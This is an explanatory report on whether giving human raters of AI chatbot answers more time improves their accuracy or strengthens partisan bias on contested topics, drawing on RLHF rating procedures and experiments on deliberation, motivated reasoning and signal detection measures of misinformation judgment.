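# Does slower thinking make human raters better judges of AI answers on contested topics?

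## How people judge AI answers, and two predictions about slower judgment

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. They use some of these judgments to train a model to produce more of the answers people liked, and others to check whether its answers are any good. Most of the answers are uncontroversial, such as email drafts, summaries and story ideas. Some touch on contested topics, meaning topics on which large groups hold opposing views about facts, values or both. Raters often have an opinion on those topics before they read the answer.

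An obvious remedy is to slow the judging down. People who have more time, or who are told to reason carefully, should catch errors they would miss in a quick reading. Some psychologists doubt this because they think people with strong political commitments use the extra thought to defend them, which would make slower judgments of political answers more biased.

### Raters and oversight judges

Raters score or compare AI answers. They are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Most of their ratings are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The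 paper is old for the field, but it sets out the rater's task in unusual detail.

The work had three steps. Contractors first wrote model answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Contractors then compared the model's own answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned from those comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, training adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because no company could pay people to read every answer that training generates. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and they compared answers to some 33,000 prompts. Their habits could therefore affect answers to questions that none of them saw.

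An oversight judge has a narrower job: deciding whether an AI's answer is correct, often with AI help and without expert knowledge. The concern is that models may come to know more than the people who check them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this job in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19. The judge reads a claim, marks it true or false, and states a confidence between 0 and 100. The judge then has three rounds of exchange with one or two AI advisers, who cite sources. The judge can ask questions but cannot open the sources. Afterward, the judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence figure and a written reason. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

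### One rating, from prompt to label

One of the claims that Rahman and colleagues used holds that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. Suppose a user puts the matter to a chatbot as a question: will my homemade cloth mask protect me as well as a surgical one? The model produces several answers. Answer A says that cloth lets more through and recommends the surgical mask. Answer B says, in a warmer tone and with a tip about washing, that the difference is too small to matter. (The question and both answers are invented; the procedure is the one Ouyang and colleagues describe.)

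The rater first assesses each answer separately, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions such as whether it gives harmful advice or expresses an opinion or a moral judgment. The rater then ranks all the answers from best to worst and is encouraged to tie those that seem equally good. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each pair of answers that isn't tied becomes one training example, so a ranking of four produces up to six examples and a ranking of nine up to 36. Each example consists of the question, the preferred answer and the lower-ranked answer, and the reward model learns from it to score the preferred answer higher.

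The ranking doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a rater who knows the research on filtration and one who merely dislikes the look of cloth masks produce the same training example if they rank the answers the same way.

Raters judge answers on more than truth. OpenAI's instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the priorities changed during the project. Contractors were told to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) also puts truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in its sample instructions. A rater told to put helpfulness first could defend ranking B first for its tone and practical tip despite some doubts about its facts, but that would be hard to justify if truthfulness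 and harmlessness took priority. So even if few top-ranked answers in such data are truthful, raters may have spotted the falsehoods.

The instructions did ask raters to take a stand where the facts were clear, including on politics. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The good answer rejects the premise, and an answer saying the matter is "not totally clear" counts as misleading.

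A rater's prior belief, meaning what she thought about the matter before seeing the answer, can affect the mask comparison in more than one way. Rahman and colleagues observe that even a sound general belief, such as that masks protect against COVID-19, does not enable a person to evaluate the specific claim about cloth. A rater who holds that belief might dislike answer A because it sounds like criticism of masks. A rater who thinks all masks are useless might like A for the same bad reason, or might prefer B because it denies that one mask is better than another. Because general attitudes do not reliably predict which answer a rater will prefer, bias is hard to detect in a single rating.

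### Contested facts and contested values

How much aerosol a fabric stops can be measured, even though people argue about masks. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a dataset whose labels are based on expert checks against scientific journal articles. A person who marks such a claim true or false is either right or wrong, however strongly anyone feels about it.

Whether schools should require masks is a different kind of question. Evidence about filtration is relevant, but two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the policy because they weigh children's comfort, individual liberty and the risk to others differently. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, note that American partisans differ in their preferences and values, but also over factual matters such as whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, where one might expect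 beliefs to converge on the public evidence. From here on, "accuracy" means matching the right answer to a contested factual question.

A judgment about values can still be better or worse. It can be considered, meaning that the rater has weighed the main reasons on each side. It can be even-handed, meaning that a rater who marks down a one-sided answer in favour of school mask rules also marks down an equally one-sided answer against them. It can also be stable, though this is a demanding standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that RLHF assumes raters have preferences about the answers in front of them and that the rating task captures those preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other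 cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and these change with the wording or the day. On this account, a genuine preference stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they choose.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the stability of ratings doesn't show whether raters disagree about values or about what a word means. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will rate consistently, and their disagreement will look like a clash of values.

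Actual AI answers often mix the two kinds of content. An answer that recommends a mask rule usually relies on claims about how well masks work. More thought might correct a rater's view of those claims without changing her view of the recommendation, and a single overall score would not show which view had changed.

### Intuition and deliberation

Deliberation means slow, effortful reasoning by one person, as opposed to a first intuitive response or a group discussion. The contrast between intuition and deliberation comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories on which two kinds of processing contribute to human judgment. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish the two by their use of working memory, the limited mental workspace in which a person holds and manipulates information. Type 1, or intuitive, processing runs automatically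 and does not require working memory. Type 2, or reflective, processing depends on it heavily because it involves hypothetical thinking, in which a person sets aside what she believes and works out what would follow if something else were true. Many authors call the two System 1 and System 2.

In the version that Evans and Stanovich defend, Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. The rater reads answer A and immediately feels that it is wrong. She may act on that feeling and rank B first, or she may stop to consider what she would expect to be true of household fabric if A were right, and compare that with what she knows.

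Evans and Stanovich list equating "slow" with "correct" and "fast" with "biased" among the common fallacies about their theory. Reflection can end in error, and a fast response is not necessarily intuitive. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, goes further and disputes the assumption that some responses can only come from deliberation. An epidemiologist, for example, might well see what is wrong with answer B in two seconds. Other critics reject the division into two kinds of processing and hold that a single kind explains the same findings.

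Whether more thinking improves a rating remains a practical question despite these disputes, but they do affect how to interpret the time raters spend on a task. Ten minutes gives a rater the opportunity to deliberate, but some raters will spend the time rereading the same sentence or thinking about something else.

### What ten minutes should do

A rater might have one minute or ten for the mask comparison discussed earlier. She has no search engine in either case, so the extra nine minutes give her more time to think but no new information.

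The classical account predicts that the rater will judge better with ten minutes than with one. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, trace this prediction to the idea that a central function of analytic thinking is to correct or prevent false intuitions. On this account, misleading content succeeds because it appeals to intuition, by stirring emotion or moral outrage or by catching the eye, and because people are sparing with mental effort and often don't stop to reflect. The rater would judge worse with one minute because she thinks too little in that time. Given ten, she would notice that answer B gives no grounds for its claim and mark it down whether or not it favors her side.

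The rival account is called motivated System 2 reasoning, and its best-known advocate is Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale. It holds that people use deliberation to reach a conclusion they want, in this case one that protects the standing of their political or cultural group. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, summarize the claim as people using reasoning to rationalize content that agrees with their ideology. A rater whose group favors cloth masks would spend the nine minutes looking for faults in answer A and excuses for answer B. A rater on the other side would do the reverse, and the two would end up disagreeing more than they did at the start.

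Rating AI answers might suit this second process. Ross and colleagues raise the possibility that motivated reasoning needs some ambiguity, and so appears mainly where a falsehood is not blatant. A fluent AI answer with a subtle error would provide plenty of ambiguity. But a contractor rating answers in private has no audience from her own group to please, which might make the process less likely. Both accounts developed around political beliefs and news headlines, so applying them to AI answers is an extrapolation.

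A third possibility is that deliberation simply makes raters use their prior beliefs more consistently, with no motive to protect them. To an observer, this can look just like the second possibility. Tappin and colleagues point out that information that offends a person's political identity usually also contradicts specific things the person already believes. If she rates it poorly, the cause could be loyalty to the group, or it could be the ordinary habit of judging new claims against old beliefs, which people also follow on nonpolitical topics. The paper's argument concerns people who are better at reasoning, but it extends naturally to people who have more time.

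An example shows how this could make raters disagree more. Suppose one rater thinks there is a 20% chance that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, and another thinks there is an 80% chance. Answer A cites a study, and both raters think such a citation is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, takes the first rater from 20% to 33% and the second from 80% to 89%. Both have moved toward the claim by the correct amount given their starting points, but they are still 56 points apart. With only one minute to judge, they might not have consulted their prior beliefs, and both might have put the claim at 60% because the answer was well written. The slower judgments are further apart, even though neither rater was defending her prior belief.

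The table sets out what each possibility implies for the change from one minute to ten.

| | Classical account | Motivated account | Consistent use of prior beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer that suits the rater's side | Rating falls | Rating rises | Rises if she already believed the claim, falls if she already doubted it |
| True answer that goes against her side | Rating rises relative to false answers | Rating falls | Falls if she already doubted the claim, rises if she already believed it |
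| Distance between raters on opposite sides | No increase | Increases | Can increase wherever their prior beliefs differ, on political topics or any others |

The accounts in the last two columns predict different results when raters share a prior belief but differ in group loyalty. If two raters are equally sure that cloth masks work well, but only one belongs to a group that cares about the issue, extra time should affect them differently under the motivated account and similarly under the third possibility. The third possibility also implies that ten minutes should make a rater more accurate if their beliefs about masks are mostly right, and could make them less accurate if those beliefs are mostly wrong.

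The classical account applies less well to contested values, because there may be no error for slower thinking to correct. More time could still help a rater think of more of the considerations that matter to her, which should make her rating depend less on whichever came to mind first. But it could just as easily help her find better arguments for the side she started on.

The accounts can also be true together. Tappin and colleagues note that careful reasoners could be more accurate overall than careless ones and still show a larger political slant. A rater given ten minutes instead of one might catch an invented statistic she would otherwise have missed, but also become more lenient toward answers from her own side. Her discernment (the difference between her belief in true claims and in false ones) would rise, and so would her congruency effect (the extra approval she gives a claim because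 it fits her views).

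## How to tell better judgment from stronger bias

It is hard to detect a rater who becomes both more accurate and more partisan using the usual measure, the percentage of claims a person judges correctly. That percentage mixes the ability to tell true from false with a tendency to accept or reject claims. If half the claims on a test are true, someone who accepts every claim and someone who rejects every claim both score 50%. If nine in ten are true, the person who accepts every claim scores 90% without reading any of them. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026), a survey about Russia's war against Ukraine, therefore measured the ability and the tendency separately.

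### Four kinds of claim

Researchers learn more when they sort claims both as true or false and as congenial (favorable to the judge's own side) or uncongenial (unfavorable to it). They then record how often judges accept each of the four kinds.

These figures are used to calculate two measures. Discernment is the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted. The congruency effect is the share of congenial claims accepted minus the share of uncongenial claims accepted. The formula for discernment appears in Pennycook and Rand's review of the field, available from Brewminate as *The Psychology of Fake News*. The table gives an invented set of fast judgments and two results that slower judgment might produce. A quarter of the claims are true and congenial, a quarter true and uncongenial, a quarter false and congenial, and a quarter false and uncongenial.

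| | Fast | Slow, if the classical account is right | Slow, if the motivated account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial true claims accepted | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Congenial false claims accepted | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Uncongenial true claims accepted | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Uncongenial false claims accepted | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Congruency effect | 20 points | 20 points | 30 points |
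| Judgments that are correct | 65% | 70% | 65% |

In the classical column, slower judges no longer believe some false claims on both sides. In the motivated column, they accept 5 points more of the claims that suit them, true or false, and 5 points less of the claims that don't. The motivated judges are right as often as before because their new mistakes and new successes cancel out. A researcher with only their accuracy score would report that slowing down made no difference.

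Results can also fall between the two columns. If slower judges checked only the answers they disliked, they would catch more false claims only when those claims favored the other side. The four figures would then be 80, 50, 60 and 20%. Discernment would rise to 35 points and the congruency effect to 25.

Studies that use only false claims have a different weakness. Suppose slower judges accept every kind of claim 10 percentage points less often, whether it is true or false. They catch more false claims, but they also wrongly reject more true ones by the same margin. Neither discernment nor the congruency effect has changed, but a study without true claims would show an improvement.

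### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, makes these ideas more precise. It assumes that each claim seems more or less true to the judge, and that she accepts any claim that seems true enough to pass a certain threshold. She may then believe a false claim because true and false claims look much alike to her, or because her threshold is low.

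Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply two standard formulas to news headlines. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims the judge accepts and F is the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell true claims from false ones. The threshold is

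c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means a rater leans toward rejecting claims, and a negative c means she leans toward accepting them. Partisan bias is her c for uncongenial claims minus her c for congenial ones. It measures how much more convincing a claim has to be before she accepts it when it goes against her side.

For the fast judgments in the table, congenial claims have z(H) = 0.84 and z(F) = 0, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42. Uncongenial claims have z(H) = 0.25 and z(F) = −0.52, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. Partisan bias is the difference between the two c values, 0.56. In the classical column, average sensitivity rises from 0.81 to 1.09, while partisan bias rises only from 0.56 to 0.59. In the motivated column, most of the change is in partisan bias, which rises from 0.56 to 0.86, while average sensitivity rises only from 0.81 to 0.86.

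The small movements arise because the z scale treats a step near 0% or 100% as larger than the same step near 50%, so a slight change in bias can appear on one scale and not the other. Perfect scores are also a problem because z is infinite at 100%. One common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims. A person who accepts all four true claims of a given kind then counts as accepting 87.5% of them, so individual scores based on a handful of claims are rough.

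Batailler and colleagues used the formulas to reanalyze two studies of headlines from which Pennycook and Rand had concluded in 2019 that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking than through partisan bias. Participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers that measures the tendency to think past a first intuition. As Pennycook and Rand had found, people with higher test scores had higher sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling true headlines from false ones. But participants also set a lower threshold for headlines that suited their politics than for those that didn't, and the size of this gap was not reliably related to test scores. People with higher scores also tended to reject more headlines of every kind, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two studies and in the combined data.

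That pattern resembles the classical column, but it comes from comparing different people. To learn what happens when the same person thinks for longer, we need an experiment like Bago and Rand's, in which each participant gave a quick answer and then a considered one.

Some of the dispute is over what "bias" means. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, point out that Pennycook and Rand equated partisan bias with poorer discernment among congenial claims than among uncongenial ones. The motivated column shows bias under the threshold definition but not under Pennycook and Rand's, because discernment is 30 points for both kinds of claim. The threshold definition is more useful for AI ratings, where the worry is that a rater will favor her own side's answers whether or not they are true.

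Across four experiments with 2,423 participants, Gawronski and colleagues found that people could distinguish true political statements from false ones to a considerable extent but still showed a strong partisan bias. Their bias was unrelated to how well they told true from false. It predicted who believed or shared false statements better than that ability did, and it was larger where people were more confident. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, a later review (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), adds a person's overall threshold as a separate factor, which accounts for judges who become more suspicious of everything. All of this evidence comes from headlines and short statements, whereas an AI answer several paragraphs long may contain both true and false claims.

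### Why a congruency effect does not prove a motive

A gap in thresholds shows that people treat the two sides' claims differently, but prior beliefs could produce that gap without any group loyalty.

Suppose a rater is 80% sure that surgical masks filter better than cloth ones, and a stranger gives his opinion. She thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who would be right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, who would be right half the time. If he agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises the chance that he is an expert from 50% to 60%. If he disagrees, it lowers the chance to 34%. Even if she doesn't care about masks, she trusts him less because someone who contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be wrong.

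Over the years, the same reasoning will lead her to rely on sources that seem to have been right before and to doubt claims those sources reject. If people on opposite sides rely on different sources, each side will doubt the other's claims. Participants in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) learned about sources in roughly this way. They began with a partisan bias, but once they got feedback on who had been right, they came to trust credible sources from either party.

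People also mention their existing knowledge when asked to explain their judgments. *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (2026) describes a diary study in which 38 Australians collected 254 examples of what they considered misinformation during the 2025 federal election. The most common reason they gave, in 28% of cases, was that the claim contradicted something they already knew, followed by perceived bias, at 22%. We can't use such answers to tell better judgment from stronger bias, because a person protecting a cherished belief would probably also call it knowledge.

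Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experiments have the same problem. They discuss two designs. In Outcome Switching, participants read about the same research methods, but some are told that the study's conclusion suits their politics and others that it doesn't. In Party Cues, participants read the same information, endorsed either by their own side or by the other. If ratings differ, researchers often conclude that the participants' motives distorted their reasoning.

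That conclusion depends on excludability, the condition that being assigned to one version or the other affects the ratings only by changing the participant's motivation. Tappin and colleagues argue that the assignment often changes other things as well. For example, raters might be given one of two versions of a filtration study, one in which surgical masks filter better and one in which cloth masks do. A rater whose group favors cloth may prefer the second version because she wants it to be true, or because it fits everything she has read about masks. Random assignment makes the two groups of raters comparable, but it cannot separate these explanations, because switching the result changes both whether she wants the study to be true and how well it fits her beliefs. An endorsement from her own party similarly affects her motivation and also gives her evidence about whether she is likely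 to agree with the policy.

In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) similarly suggest that findings on climate opinion fit two explanations equally well. People may be engaging in motivated reasoning, or they may be trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

### Replies to the Bayesian objection

Ditto and colleagues (2019) defend the standard experiments in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. They had pooled 51 studies in which liberals and conservatives evaluated nearly identical information that supported or challenged their politics. Both groups rated the information more favorably, by a similar amount, when it supported their politics. Baron and Jost objected that it is rational to evaluate new information in light of prior beliefs.

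Ditto and colleagues reply that this confuses judging evidence with updating a belief. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with the strength of new evidence, so the prior should affect the final belief. But the rule doesn't specify how to judge the strength of the evidence, and they hold that a person should judge it by independent standards, such as the quality of a study's methods. Someone who judged evidence only by its fit with her beliefs would accept whatever supported them and could never learn that she was wrong. They therefore chose 51 studies that asked people to evaluate the information itself and left out studies that had only measured general attitudes afterward.

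The reply is convincing when the judge can inspect the evidence. It is weaker for the stranger, who gave the rater nothing to inspect, so whether he agreed with her was one of her few clues to his expertise. Even then, to be consistent, she must lower her confidence in surgical masks from 80% to about 63% when he disagrees, and her prior belief doesn't excuse her if she stays at 80%.

The Bayesian explanation takes the rater's 80% prior as given, but motives may have shaped that prior. She may hold the belief because her friends do, or because she has spent years dismissing reports against it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, observe that people who believe something because they are motivated to believe it respond to new information much like people who believe it on good evidence. Her rating could therefore follow correctly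 from her prior and still result from loyalty to her group.

This reply is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If every prior belief may be motivated, no pattern of responses to evidence would count against the theory. To test it, researchers must know people's prior beliefs or make sure that nobody has a relevant one. Kahan similarly argues on the Cultural Cognition Project website that people have political predispositions but no existing beliefs on a novel issue, so researchers can study the two separately.

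### Experiments that hold prior beliefs constant

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which participants' prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message over another. He asked each participant for a median estimate on a political question, a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. The participant then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than this estimate, and judged whether the source was truthful. In the mask example, disagreement reduced the rater's trust because she started at 80%. Had she started at 50%, she would have learned nothing about the stranger's expertise from his opinion. Thaler's participants were in that position, so a Bayesian among them would trust both messages equally. Instead, participants put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime,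 climate change and gun laws.

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) ran two experiments with 1,411 participants, assigning identities at random so that the groups did not differ in prior knowledge. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, a sham personality test placed participants on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as one crediting Spain with more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. People set a lower threshold for accepting statements that favored their team, so even a trivial identity can produce a partisan bias. The experiments don't show how much of the bias among real partisans has this origin, because real partisans differ in what they know as well as in what they want.

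Little and Nunnari found less evidence of motivated reasoning with realistic political material. Their test assumes that a rational learner's final belief should not depend on the order in which information arrives. In their first study, participants evaluated real ballot propositions and saw a partisan endorsement either before or after reading reasons for or against. If the endorsement made participants want to side with the party, it should have biased how they judged the reasons that followed, and so had more effect when it came first, but it did not. Participants did rate reasons that matched the endorsement as more persuasive, the kind of result that earlier researchers had often taken as evidence of motivated reasoning.

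In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to support it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many believe and arises mainly when people are arguing. Most raters only evaluate answers, so their task is closer to the first study, but a rater who has to defend her score in writing may be closer to the second.

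What a rater wants to be true and what she already believes could easily both affect the same judgment. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto ran four studies with 4,010 participants, comparing blinded and unblinded evaluations of politically relevant science. They found that preferences and prior beliefs each biased people's judgments independently. The remedy for biased AI ratings therefore depends on which influence is stronger. Better information should help a rater who is misled by false prior beliefs, but it may do little for one who wants her side to be right.

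### Which claims, and whose answer key

All these measures depend on which claims the researchers choose. Suppose the pro-Democratic claims in a study are 10 points more believable than the pro-Republican ones. Even without bias, a sample of Democrats would show a congruency effect of 10 points, and a sample of Republicans would show one of −10. The error disappears when both parties judge the same claims and are weighted equally. In an unweighted sample of 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, the error is 4 points.

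Bago and Rand combined the two parties in this way. Each participant judged 16 headlines, four for each combination of party and truth, drawn at random from a pool of 24. Recruiting more participants makes the averages for those 24 headlines more precise but doesn't make the headlines more representative of political news.

This problem especially affects comparisons between the parties, because claims congenial to one party are uncongenial to the other. Batailler and colleagues found a larger partisan bias among Republicans than among Democrats, whereas Ditto and colleagues found no difference across their 51 studies. Baron and Jost suspected that researchers had picked topics likely to produce equal bias. Ditto and colleagues replied that the topics ranged from gun control and abortion to taxes and immigration, and that nobody could define the full population of political opinions needed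 to draw a fair sample.

False claims can also differ from true ones in ways that have nothing to do with their content. Gawronski and colleagues note that studies of fake news commonly show false headlines with dubious outlets and true ones with mainstream outlets, so a participant can score well by recognizing the outlet. They removed the sources in their own experiments. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues warn in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* that researchers have used so many improvised sets of items and ways of asking about them that it is unclear whether their results can be compared.

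The other weak point is the answer key. The Australian diary study used an independent fact checker, and the AI debate study of COVID-19 claims used expert labels. A cheaper method would be to treat the majority verdict of other raters as correct. But if most of those raters share a political slant, a rater who shares it will score higher on both discernment and d′ than one who resists it, even if their judgment is no better.

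Mistakes in an expert key can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If two of ten congenial claims marked "true" are popular falsehoods, partisans earn credit for believing them. More deliberation could then lower a rater's measured accuracy by leading her to doubt those two claims. Value questions have no key, so researchers cannot calculate discernment, but they can still check whether raters are even-handed.

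## Experiments that make people think more or less about political claims

To separate the effect of thinking from differences in what people know, researchers have to change how much people think and keep everything else the same. Bago and Rand did this by limiting both the time and the mental capacity people had for a first answer.

### One headline, two answers

Participants first memorized a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then saw a headline from social media and had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, to say whether it accurately described a real event. Remembering the dots took up working memory, so even a fast reader would have little left for reasoning. Participants saw the same headline again, with no dots and no deadline, and gave a final answer.

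In this design, people who have just committed to an answer may stick with it (anchoring), which would hide some of the effect of thinking. Bago and Rand therefore had a separate group judge each headline only once, without limits. They recruited 1,012 people for the two groups through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The researchers had already tried the procedure on 623 people with politically neutral headlines. Participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones in their second answers than in their first. If the procedure had not improved judgments of neutral headlines, a lack of change on political headlines would have meant little.

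Participants believed false political headlines less once they had time to think, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. In the statistical model, the coefficient for this improvement was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52), which means that the ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one rose by 43%. For example, if people in a hurry accepted 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones (invented figures), an improvement of this size would reduce the share of false headlines they accepted to about 23%.

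Participants also favored headlines that suited their party, but they did so about equally in both answers. The motivated account predicts that this preference grows with thought. The estimated change was 0.004 on the same scale, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. That range includes a small increase in partisanship, but even its upper limit is below the smallest plausible gain in discernment.

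Comparing hurried participants with the group that answered once is a second way to measure the effect of haste. The hurried participants believed more false headlines from both sides and fewer true headlines that went against their own party. Haste did not affect their belief in true headlines that favored their party. Thinking therefore made people more willing to accept unwelcome true news, the reverse of what the motivated account predicts. Bago and Rand had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

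Anchoring appeared only for political headlines that went against people's own politics. On those, people who answered once did better than people giving their second answer, believing fewer of the false headlines and more of the true ones. If the same holds for AI ratings, a company that collects a quick score and then asks the rater to reconsider could get worse judgments than one that asks for a single score and lets the rater take her time.

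Bago and Rand acknowledge that their participants believed few of the false headlines even when rushed, so the sample may have lacked the people most likely to fall for them. The low rate of belief also suggests that many of the headlines were easy to doubt.

### A deadline without the memory task

Because Bago and Rand combined a deadline with a memory task, their results don't show the effect of a deadline alone. Sultan, Tump and colleagues used only a deadline in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). They randomly assigned 760 American Democrats and Republicans to judge 32 headlines with either six seconds per headline or no time limit. They had dropped headlines that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong in earlier testing, and ones that many people recognized. Both groups earned five pence per correct answer.

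Accuracy was 72.7% without the deadline and 69.6% with it, a difference of about one headline in 32. Sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Participants in both groups leaned toward calling headlines false, and the deadline did not reliably change that tendency.

The deadline did not detectably change partisan bias either. Without the time limit, participants set a lower threshold for headlines that suited their politics, an effect of 0.21. The time limit changed this effect by an estimated 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08. This is stronger evidence against a large change than Bago and Rand had, but the interval still includes changes of more than a third of the original effect.

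The two experiments had different results for true headlines. In Bago and Rand's main comparison, haste affected belief only in false headlines, whereas Sultan and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on both true and false ones. Sultan's participants judged each headline only once, so the experiment is more like Bago and Rand's comparison between groups, where haste did lead people to judge fewer true headlines correctly.

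Sultan and colleagues did find one result that favors the motivated account. Without the deadline, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed somewhat more partisan bias, and with the deadline this pattern was not detectable. But the difference between the two conditions was too uncertain to establish that the deadline was responsible.

Familiarity had a much larger effect than politics. People were far more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and this tendency was slightly stronger without the deadline. So a rater with plenty of time could still favor an AI answer that repeats a common misconception, because it sounds familiar.

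### Conspiracy stories and climate arguments

A headline gives the reader little to reason about. In later experiments, the same team used whole paragraphs, which are closer to the AI answers that human raters read.

In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022) asked people how far they agreed with explanations of events such as the death of Princess Diana. For each event, a participant read the official account, a conspiracy theory, or a text that raised doubts about the official account without offering another. The researchers reasoned that if deliberation makes people more accurate, everyone should agree less with the conspiracy theories after thinking. If it instead makes people's judgments fit their existing beliefs better, only people who already doubt conspiracies should become more accurate, and believers might become less accurate.

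Neither prediction held up well. In the first study, which tested 1,028 participants on famous theories, deliberation had no effect. The second study used less familiar theories and a format that allowed a tighter deadline. Among its 1,000 participants, deliberation improved accuracy for those who had started out either strongly opposed or strongly attracted to conspiratorial thinking, but not for those in between.

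The gain among believers is hard to explain if deliberation only strengthens existing beliefs. If it corrects errors in general, we would expect people in the middle to gain too. Extra time may not have helped with the Moon landing because people settled their views on it long ago. But the two studies also differed in format, so comparing them can't show that familiarity made the difference.

The climate experiments gave a clearer answer. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) used real arguments from a website that collects them for and against various positions. In one, the claim that twentieth-century warming falls within the natural range of the past 3,000 years is backed by temperature figures and studies from scientific journals. This argument resembles a well-written but wrong AI answer much more than a fake headline does.

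The two experiments had 1,007 and 1,266 American participants. Each participant read six arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. One group had to remember a dot pattern and answer within 28 seconds, roughly the average reading time. The other group had no memory task or time limit.

The researchers also asked participants about their party and, separately, about their beliefs on climate change. Party and beliefs were only moderately correlated, and most participants in both parties accepted that humans cause climate change. The researchers could therefore separate party loyalty from the use of prior beliefs, which the headline studies had not done.

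The table shows how much more or less people agreed with arguments against human-caused climate change when they were free to think.

| Participants | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All who accept human-caused climate change | −8.1 points | −8.5 points |
| All who deny it | +13.2 points | +10.1 points |
| Republicans who accept it | −6.2 points | −5.9 points |
| Republicans who deny it | +14.3 points | +13.8 points |

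Republicans moved in opposite directions depending on what they already believed. Once the researchers accounted for prior beliefs, deliberation did not detectably increase the influence of party. This is the third possibility from the start of the report, that thinking makes people apply their prior beliefs more consistently. People with correct beliefs became more accurate, and people with false beliefs became less accurate.

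Deliberation had little effect on agreement with the arguments for human-caused climate change. Bago and colleagues suspected that people already knew these arguments and needed no extra time to judge them. They checked by asking another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was. The less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation strengthened the influence of prior beliefs, with a correlation of −0.64 across the arguments.

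The experiments can't show whether people were trying to be accurate or defending what they believed. Bago and colleagues prefer the first explanation, partly because people also reason from prior beliefs on topics where they have nothing to defend. They add that people defending a belief should do so most strongly on familiar arguments, where the belief is presumably strongest, but the data show the opposite. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because people may already have a stock reply to a familiar argument and could then defend their belief without extra time.

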